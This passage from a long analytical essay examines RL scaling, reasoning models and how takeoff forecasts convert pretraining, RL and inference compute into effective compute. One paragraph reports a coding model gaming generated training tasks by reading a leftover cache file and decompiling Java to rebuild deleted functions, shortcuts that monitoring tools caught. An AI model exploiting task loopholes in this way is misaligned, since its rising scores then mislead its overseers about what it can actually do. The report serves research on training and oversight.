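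Reusing a pretrained model extends the boost only slightly. Suppose a lab that used 100 units of compute each for pretraining and RL gets four times the total budget, or 800 units. It would have 700 units for RL if it pretrained again at the same size, and 800 if it kept the old pretrained model.

### Ord's estimate of the returns

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025) that RL has become expensive and yields little improvement per FLOP. Ord's evidence comes mainly from the two o1 charts. A later version of the charts, with numbers on the compute axes, shows that both span a 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, more inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%.

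An OOM of inference was therefore worth about 30 percentage points, and an OOM of RL about 16. At those rates, a lab would need 100 times the inference or about 4,000 times the RL compute to gain 60 points. Ord rounds the RL figure up to 10,000, which is four OOMs, twice as many as inference needs. A chart from the o3 launch supports the rounding. It shows scores on another version of the AIME rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by a factor of 10,000 across o1's and o3's training.

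He also compared models at equal scores. With ten times as much RL as o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which matches the rule because a factor of three is about half an OOM. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 had, so this comparison adds little evidence for the rule.

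Ord then converts RL compute into its pretraining equivalent. Each jump from one GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Based on work by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord estimates that matching one such jump would take about 1,000 times more inference. Doubling the OOMs again gives a factor of 1,000,000 for RL. This conversion is the shakiest step because small errors in the exponents multiply. The rate Jones measured for Hex, 1.2 OOMs of search per OOM of training, would give a factor of about 60,000 instead.

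Increasing RL compute a millionfold from Grok 4's scale would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centers as large as the one that trained it, then running them on five years of the world's electricity. A 60,000-fold increase is also out of reach. Ord concluded in November 2025 that labs might get another jump or two from 10 or 100 times more RL, but that RL scaling would no longer be cheap after that. Cursor has since reported that Composer 1.5 kept improving on its internal coding benchmark as RL grew 20-fold, but most of that growth happened while RL still used less compute than pretraining.

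### Why the returns might be low

Ord's explanation starts with how little feedback RL provides. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that a model late in pretraining learns about 3 bits from each token. In RL, a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit for an entire attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt, pretraining on the same number of tokens would provide about 30,000 times as much information.

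A LessWrong commenter on *How Well Does RL Scale* pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If RL were always 30,000 times less informative, its curve would shift to the right on a logarithmic axis but keep the same slope. The slope would be flatter only if RL became less informative as it scaled up.

Ord agreed, and found a likely cause in DeepSeek's data on R1's training. R1's attempts grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If capability depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this growth in length halves the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute.

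The commenter guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, well below Ord's million. Keeping attempts short would help, but not much with the long projects that make up AI research. Cursor has been working on improving the feedback. Its models' attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is hard to tell from a single grade at the end which decision went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted short hints at the point of a mistake and trained the model to act without the hint as it would have with it, which gives the model much more to learn from in each long attempt.

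### How much came from longer thinking

RL also makes longer chains of thought useful, and Ord argues that most of the gains so far came from the extra length. In an October 2025 essay, he compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its likely base model, the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token budgets and measured how far the base model fell below it at the same number of tokens. He credited that gap to RL and the rest of the improvement to longer chains.

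| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The data came from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, in which Anson Ho and Arden Berg credited about half of the improvement to RL and half to longer output. They attributed all of Sonnet 3.7's gain with thinking mode off to RL. Ord notes that even in that mode, the model's answers were about twice as long as the base model's, so some of that gain came from length.

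The split is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Without RL, the base model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so the larger gain needed both RL and the extra tokens. The split also describes an early reasoning model that had probably received very little RL.

One commenter on LessWrong replied that RL is valuable mainly because it raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, since letting an older model think for much longer doesn't turn it into a newer one. The commenter expected the next 1,000-fold increase in RL compute to bring at least as much improvement as the last. Ord agreed that RL made longer thinking productive, but was concerned that the lab then has to pay for that thinking every time someone uses the model. The two disagree mostly about whether customers will pay for it, which matters less when a lab uses the model for its own research.

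### How well the estimate has held up

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that on tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more thinking often takes less compute than more RL. But it was skeptical of the factor of 10,000, which depends on slopes read from a few points on OpenAI's charts. Those charts describe the first two generations of reasoning models, when RL was such a small part of training that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

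Epoch noted that an improved RL recipe from Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. If OpenAI has doubled its slope since o1, a tenfold increase in RL compute now helps about as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of 10,000 drops to 100. But Khatri and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale, so their result only shows how much the answer can depend on the recipe.

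Token counts also suggest that models have improved faster than Ord's rule predicts. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. If RL were the only cause, Ord's rule would imply that RL compute grew about 75-fold in eight months. Better pretraining, better algorithms and training on other models' reasoning traces probably explain much of the improvement. Training on those traces turns inference into training data, as in the cycle Ord described.

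### RL scaling laws

Controlled experiments give better evidence about the shape of the curve than product launches do. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs. They found that the pass rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. With B = 2, about what they found for their best recipe in one set of runs, a third of C_mid gives 10% of the possible gain and three times C_mid gives 90%. Ten times C_mid gives 99%, so further compute adds almost nothing.

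They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. This matters for forecasting because labs could already make such predictions for pretraining but not for RL. The predictions only cover problems like those the model trained on, though scores on the 2024 AIME also rose consistently.

The law holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and labs can change both. Many of the techniques that Khatri and colleagues tested mainly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling. Others, including larger batches, longer attempts and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling. The more precise arithmetic raised it from 52% to 61% in one test. A larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. OpenAI's nearly straight line across four OOMs may be a series of these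 curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last, though outsiders can't check.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how pretraining affects RL. They used chess because training many language models at different scales would have cost too much. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on puzzles. A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

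Models with lower pretraining error performed better after RL. They also gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and this gain rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that lowering pretraining error also improved the performance of Cursor's commercial model after RL.

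The best division of compute shifted toward RL as the total grew. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best divisions rose from 5% to 32%. RL's share may not keep rising. In the simplified theoretical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining always gets the largest share, while RL's share rises with the budget at first and then falls.

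If performance rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute, and an OOM of RL is worth a fraction s of an OOM of pretraining, then the best split spends s FLOP on RL for every FLOP on pretraining. Ord's estimate gives s = 1/3, so RL's best share would be 25% of training compute. The LessWrong commenter's guess would make it 33% to 40%.

Grok 4 and Composer 1.5 went well beyond that, which suggests that xAI and Cursor expected higher returns. But there are other possible reasons. High-quality text for pretraining is limited, and a company that reuses a pretrained model doesn't pay for it again. Some skills, such as using a particular set of software tools, may also be hard to learn without reinforcement learning.

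### Running out of things to practice on

Even with enough chips, a lab needs tasks that are hard enough to learn from and easy enough to grade. Khatri and colleagues scaled up RL by training repeatedly on the same problems. Performance levelled off at a higher point when they dropped each problem once the model was solving it at least 90% of the time, but this leaves fewer useful problems as training goes on. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that labs might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied problems.

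Cursor ran into this problem with Composer 2.5, which began to solve most of its training tasks partway through RL. The company chose and created harder tasks during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one method, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's original tests. Existing software can supply many tasks this way.

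Generated tasks can have loopholes, however. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to work out the signature of a function that the agent had deleted. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor caught these tricks with monitoring tools. A lab that missed them would have used its RL compute to teach the model to look for shortcuts, while the model's scores still rose.

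Building tasks is also hard to include in a takeoff model because it uses human and AI labor as well as FLOP. Davidson listed the omission of data and training environments as a limitation of his own model. If AI systems get good at writing and checking tasks, they could remove much of the limit on task supply. That would work best for goals like faster code, where a computer can measure the result. It is less clear how well it would work for choosing research questions, since nobody may know for months whether a choice was good. Epoch considered it highly uncertain how well RL on math and code would carry over to such fuzzier work.

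### Does RL add ability or draw out what is there?

If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, the pretrained model limits how far RL can take it. Researchers disagree about whether RL does more than that. As Shen and colleagues summarize the debate, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models given many attempts at each problem solved at least as many as their RL-trained versions, while Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that RL could combine existing skills into new ones.

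The chess experiments partly support both views. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. RL consistently improved the score on a single attempt. For larger models, it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that chance more than RL did.

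Making a model more reliable could matter nearly as much for a takeoff as giving it new abilities. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. A lab can make up for unreliable steps by running many attempts and using automatic checks to pick out a correct one, but research often lacks such checks.

The limit is more serious for forecasts in which AI goes far beyond human experts. AlphaGo Zero surpassed them through RL alone, but it could play millions of games and have every result scored correctly. Language models start from human text because a random model would almost never earn a reward, and the chess results suggest that RL keeps depending on that starting point. A lab that scales up only its RL compute should therefore expect to hit a ceiling sooner than one that also scales up pretraining.

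## Combining three kinds of compute into one effective-compute figure

To keep using the automation curves in Davidson's model and GATE, a modeller has to turn pretraining, RL and inference compute into one number, although a FLOP adds a different amount of capability in each. The modeller can add up the FLOP, treat reasoning training as an improvement in software, use exchange rates between the three kinds of compute, or infer the number from test scores.

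A hypothetical lab shows how much the choice matters.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| RL compute | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Thinking per answer | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose also that better pretraining algorithms and data triple the productivity of each FLOP every year. In the first year, the lab scales up RL from almost nothing and its model starts thinking for longer. In the second year, it only doubles its training compute.

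### Adding the FLOP

The simplest formula, and the one in GATE's footnote, gives every FLOP of training the same weight. With S for software efficiency, P for pretraining compute and R for RL compute:

effective compute = S × (P + R)

In the first year, the lab's training total rises from 101 to 300 and software efficiency triples, so effective compute grows 8.9×. In the second year, effective compute grows 6×.

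This additive formula misses most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o, the older model it was probably built on. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used less than 20% more training compute for o1 than for GPT-4o, so the formula would give the two models almost the same effective compute, although o1 scored far higher in mathematics and science.

### Reasoning as a one-time gain in software

Another approach is to count the arrival of reasoning models as a single large improvement in algorithms:

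effective compute = S × M × P

M is 1 for an ordinary model and larger for a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimated M by calculating how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a ratio it calls the compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPT models' benchmark scores and estimated pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, the gain for o1 at high effort was about 9×. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, the gain was between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

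Using M = 10, the hypothetical lab's effective compute grows 60× in the first year and 6× in the second.

Ho and Berg call parts of their method suspicious. The curve doesn't account for improvements in pretraining algorithms from one GPT model to the next, so it could understate the gain from reasoning. For most other model families, they had too few data points or no clear pair of models to compare. The gain also depends on the test. With its longest thinking budget, Sonnet 3.7 gained four times as much on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch checked, and little on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess where a photograph was taken.

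Some people doubt that this conversion makes sense. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists RL and long reasoning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. The conversion works for tasks that both kinds of model can do, because a small reasoning model can match a larger ordinary one. But if no amount of ordinary pretraining would let a model do a task, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Ho and Berg similarly note that when the gain is very large, there may not be enough text in the world for the equivalent pretraining run.

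A constant M also assumes that an innovation helps small and large training runs equally, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment where it didn't. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The gain from reasoning training may also depend on scale, as the gain from RL did in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments.

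The largest problem for takeoff models is the number of AI copies a lab can run, which in older ones also rises with software efficiency. Including a tenfold M in S would therefore give the lab ten times as many AI researchers. But about half of the gain came from longer thinking, for which Sonnet 3.7 wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a lab using it could run a tenth as many copies or fewer. Modellers who use M should apply it only to training and keep a separate software term for running the model.

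They also have to decide whether M applies once or every year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* considers a threefold yearly gain from improvements after pretraining, which would raise the growth of effective training compute from 25× to 75× a year. For the hypothetical lab, a yearly factor of 3 gives 18× growth in both years. The two-year total is 324×, close to the 360× from applying M once. After five years, if the lab's other inputs keep growing at their second-year pace, the yearly version gives 24 times as much effective compute as the one-time version.

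### Exchange rates

Ord's conversions, described earlier, turn RL and thinking time into equivalent amounts of pretraining. As a formula:

effective compute = S × P × (R / R₀)^s × (I / I₀)^β

I is the inference compute per answer, and R₀ and I₀ are the starting values of R and I. Each exponent is the number of OOMs of pretraining that one OOM of its input replaces. Ord's estimates are s = 1/3 for RL and β = 0.7 for inference. In the first year, pretraining contributes a factor of 2, RL contributes 100^(1/3) ≈ 4.6, inference contributes 10^0.7 ≈ 5, and software contributes 3, for a product of about 140×. The product for the second year is 7.6×.

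The first-year figure is probably too high. RL improves scores partly by teaching a model to use longer chains of thought, so multiplying the two factors counts some of the gain twice. Leaving out either factor gives about 30×. But if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI's RL may now contribute as much per OOM as inference, s rises to about 2/3 and the first-year figure to about 650×. The formula is a weak basis for forecasting because disputed evidence can move its result from 30× to 650×, but it does show which measurement would help most.

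The formula also fails at the edges. A model with no RL at all would have zero effective compute, and unlimited thinking would make any model arbitrarily capable, when the gains actually run out. Economists often handle this with a production function that has constant elasticity of substitution (CES), in which one parameter controls how easily one input replaces another:

training compute = [a × P^ρ + (1 − a) × R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

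Here a is the weight on pretraining. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, the function is addition again, apart from a constant factor. As ρ approaches 0, it becomes a product of powers, like the exchange-rate formula. With ρ below 0, the scarcer input limits the result. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion? (2025)* uses this kind of function to combine research compute with researchers' labor.

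Nobody has published a value of ρ for pretraining and RL in frontier models. The chess experiments suggest the two are imperfect substitutes, because RL was worth more to models with more pretraining. If so, s isn't a constant, and a lab that scales up RL on an old pretrained model would get less from each OOM than the formula predicts.

### Working backwards from scores

A modeller can also skip the inputs and infer effective compute from what the model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

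score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steep it is for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark to zero. The fitted capabilities were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.28 for o1 at high effort and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort.

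They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures the value of more compute, and b rises as algorithms improve. To separate the two, k was estimated within three families of Meta's open Llama models, because the models in each family share one training recipe. With k fixed at the average, 0.168, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, and the factor ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family is used for k.

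Turning the formula around gives effective compute from a score, where b₀ is the value of b in a base year:

effective compute = e^((C − b₀) / k)

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year, equivalent to 26× a year in effective compute. By the same conversion, the 0.51 gap between GPT-4o and o1 is equivalent to about 21× the compute, or between 13× and 70× using the highest and lowest values of k. This estimate of the gain from reasoning is higher than Epoch's 9× from GPQA Diamond alone, but well within Epoch's overall range.

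Effective compute grows exponentially with the capability score, so small changes in the score make large differences. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 points a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. This near-doubling almost squares the annual growth factor in effective compute, from 8× to 60×. If the hypothetical lab's scores rise at the faster rate in its first year, when it scales up RL, and at the slower rate in its second, its effective compute grows 60× in the first year and 8× in the second.

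The choice of test also matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combines Epoch's estimates of training compute with a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. It tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year. Ho and colleagues got 9-fold from a similar calculation that used the models with the best algorithms at each date and excluded distilled models.

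### One lab, five growth rates

The last column of the table uses the automation rule from the worked example at the start, in which each OOM of effective compute automates another 20% of tasks. The lab starts with 20% of tasks automated.

| Method | First year | Second year | Both years | Tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the FLOP | 8.9× | 6× | 53× | 55% |
| One-time gain of 10× | 60× | 6× | 360× | 71% |
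| Yearly gain of 3× | 18× | 18× | 324× | 70% |
| Exchange rates (Ord's) | 140× | 7.6× | 1,050× | 80% |
| Test scores | 60× | 8× | 490× | 74% |

The one-time gain matches the test scores closely partly by luck, since the lab's scores are an assumption. But all of the methods except the yearly gain show growth slowing in the second year, and they give fairly similar growth rates for that year. Their estimates differ mostly in how much the lab gained while it was scaling up RL, which is also the period that recent data on frontier models cover.

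A modeller who adds up the FLOP but estimates software efficiency from test scores would wrongly attribute to software any growth the FLOP can't explain, which is 20× in the first year (60 divided by 3) and 4× in the second. The lab's researchers would seem to have suddenly become much more productive and then much less, when the lab had only scaled up RL once. In a takeoff model, one would expect a similar jump in software progress when AI starts to speed up AI research.

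### How the AI Futures Model sets its scale

The AI Futures Model keeps the old definition of effective compute. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

The AI Futures Project originally estimated the effective compute this milestone requires from METR's time horizons, plotted by model release date. It simulated the growth of effective compute, assuming that only humans did the research, and used the results to replace each date with an effective-compute figure. It then extended the resulting trend to the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and took the effective compute at that point as the requirement. A separate curve described the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve rose to 100% at the requirement and matched the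 group's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.

Even a large error in the estimated growth of effective compute can leave the forecast date unchanged. Suppose time horizons double three times a year and an Automated Coder is 12 doublings away. If effective compute has grown tenfold a year, each OOM brings three doublings and the lab needs four more OOMs. If it has grown a hundredfold a year, each OOM brings 1.5 doublings and the lab needs eight. If growth continues at the same rate, the forecast is four years in both cases.

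The growth rate of effective compute starts to matter when one of its inputs changes. Suppose a forecast is 4 years, and training compute, which was growing fourfold a year, slows to twofold. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, software supplied the other factor of 2.5, and the slowdown extends the forecast to 5.7 years. If effective compute was growing a hundredfold, software supplied a factor of 25, and the forecast extends only to 4.7 years. A larger software share also makes a takeoff more sensitive to AI researchers doubling the rate of software progress, because the doubling applies to a larger part of total growth.

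Brendan Halstead, one of the model's builders, has said he would like to interpret its effective compute as an abstract measure of capability, or as something like ECI. He explained that the time horizon is used only to set the requirement, and that other methods could also set it, including Cotra's comparisons with the human brain.

Time horizons have been a troublesome way to set the threshold for an Automated Coder. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, wrote in December 2025 that he didn't know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The two are about ten doublings apart, which is more than three years at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. The shape of the trend matters even more. The builders expect doublings to get easier as horizons grow, because an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite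 horizon. *METR's A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032 (2026)* points out that the one parameter controlling this effect could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### New anchors in August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement. It gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the update extrapolates uplift minus 1.

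Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model instead fits the automation curve to today's uplift and its growth rate, then uses the curve to calculate the required effective compute.

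The evidence for today's uplift is poor. A METR study found that AI sped up developers by 1.04× to 1.2×, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic staff reported a speedup of about 4× in an April 2026 survey, but such reports are probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030. This range is still narrower than the one METR found for time horizons, which supports the switch, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it varies only one of the three numbers.

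The other new anchor is revenue. The builders fitted a curve in which the leading AI developer's annualized revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points of ECI, then guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on the share of its compute that a company uses to serve customers.

The model's default scale is now ECI. The builders convert effective compute to ECI with a straight line on a logarithmic axis, chosen to match the current score of 161 and the current growth of 15 points a year. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, each OOM is worth 15 points. But Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports growth of only about 8 points a year before April 2024. If the faster growth came partly from scaling up RL, the conversion applies to every future OOM a rate that the lab reached only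 during that scale-up. Kokotajlo had expected progress to fall back towards its long-run average once RL took up most of training compute.

With Kokotajlo's estimates, time horizons, uplift and revenue all give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which he found encouraging. The three methods are not independent, because he guessed the thresholds for all of them and they all use the model's path for future effective compute. The model's builders say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but may have been biased anyway.

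### What a fitted yardstick loses

An advantage of defining effective compute by results is that gains from RL or longer thinking appear in a model's scores, so nobody needs to know how many FLOP the lab used.

Defining effective compute by scores hides why a model improved. When a score rises by 15 points, a modeller can't tell whether the lab pretrained a bigger model, which it could do again with more chips, or multiplied RL compute by 100, which would be expensive to repeat. The definition is also partly circular. If scores determine effective compute and effective compute then predicts scores, the takeoff model fits past data whatever caused the progress, and it is tested only when the causes change.

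A score also depends on how long the model was allowed to think. Ho and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a particular thinking budget, and note that their scale leaves out speed and price. Two systems with equal scores can therefore be at the same point on the automation curve even if a lab can run far more copies of one than of the other. Benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, where reasoning helps most, so the scale may overstate progress on the rest of AI research.

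Some recent takeoff models avoid the single figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)* defines effective compute as the chips that run automated researchers multiplied by how much research each unit of compute produces, and treats capability separately as the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI technology improves by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ%. An AI model that solves new problems by thinking longer gains capability and may lose efficiency, whereas one version of the software multiplier M would have raised both.

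Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, track training compute, experiment compute and inference compute as separate inputs. Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data together produce capability. Capability then combines with human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute to produce better algorithms. For that last step, they ask how much research effort rises when capability rises, which a lab could in principle measure. They don't specify an exact function because they think too little is known about the returns to intelligence.

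Their approach needs data that labs haven't released. They cite two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole training process, 3.5× and 10× a year. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

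## Whether compute-to-capability mappings from the pretraining era still hold

A takeoff model has to convert effective compute, however it is calculated, into a level of capability. The conversion rules date from the years when pretraining took nearly all training compute. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson assumes that capabilities rise continuously with training compute. Both his Full Takeoff Model and GATE set a fixed amount of compute at which AI can do every task.

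Reasoning models could change the pretraining-era relationship between compute and capability in three ways. They might be more capable at every level of training compute, which would shift the curve upwards. Each additional order of magnitude of compute might add more or less capability than it used to, which would change the slope. Or most of the gains might fall on tasks with checkable answers, so no single curve would describe every task.

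### The old mapping

Denain reports in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that, above 10²⁴ FLOP, models' scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. On the hardest MATH problems, scores rose by about 17 points but varied much more. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 did better than older ones. Only DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so part of the improvement came from ordinary progress in algorithms and data, which effective compute is supposed to include.

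The takeoff models extend curves like these far beyond the data. *GATE* puts full automation at 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, close to Davidson's 10³⁶. *GATE* bases its figure on Cotra's comparisons with the brain and evolution, and treats anything from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ as plausible. It starts at the beginning of 2025 with a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At its default settings, new tasks become automatable only after about 10³⁰·⁶.

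According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, Davidson also had to assume that AI reaches full automation by improving and scaling up existing methods, without a new paradigm. Reasoning models are a borderline case. They begin as networks pretrained on text, so a modeller can treat RL as better software and leave the thresholds alone, but only if the better software acts like a multiplier on compute.

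### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

If OpenAI had kept using about 100 times more compute for each GPT generation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI newsletter Transformer. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier, though the exact amounts are uncertain.

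In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4.5 scores 137.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and two years of algorithmic improvements, and scored 11 points higher. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute. The 90% interval for GPT-4.5 is 134.9 to 139.4, so measurement error can't explain its gap with GPT-5.

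Epoch argues that OpenAI could gain more from additional compute by using it for post-training than for pretraining. Until late 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch's example, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million and $2 million. These figures are illustrative, and a footnote puts GPT-4.5's actual cost closer to Grok 4's $500 million.

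OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments and more compute for each one, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. GPT-5 therefore had both less pretraining and much more RL than GPT-4.5. Its score shows that the extra RL can make up for the smaller amount of pretraining, but not what the same RL would have done for a model of GPT-4.5's size.

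The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. Epoch counts only the final training run, but OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. And if OpenAI used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, a modeller has to decide whether to count the compute used to train that model too.

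Even before GPT-5, training compute had become a poor guide to how capable a model was relative to others. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, but Meta's very large Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly beat the best models from other labs.

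A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* gave a more extreme example, estimating that DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, each used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Adjusting for design differences narrowed the gap only to 70 to 140 times. Yet R1 scores 142.0 on the ECI and Kimi K2 scores 140.6, both above GPT-4.5. Kimi K2 is not a reasoning model, so long chains of thought can't fully explain the result. Better algorithms, better data and perhaps training on other models' outputs must account for much of it.

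### The same base, with and without reasoning

A cleaner test compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model built on the same pretrained base. The pairs below use Epoch's September 2026 scores. R1 was built on V3. The other pairs likely share a base too, judging by the models' names or by outside estimates.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | ECI, ordinary | ECI, reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
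| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1 | 129.1 | 142.7 | 13.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 | 141.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 140.6 | 146.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 135.2 | 136.2 | 1.0 |

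All six reasoning models score higher, and the 90% intervals overlap only for the Gemini pair. Outsiders have estimated the extra training compute for R1 and o1 at no more than about 20%.

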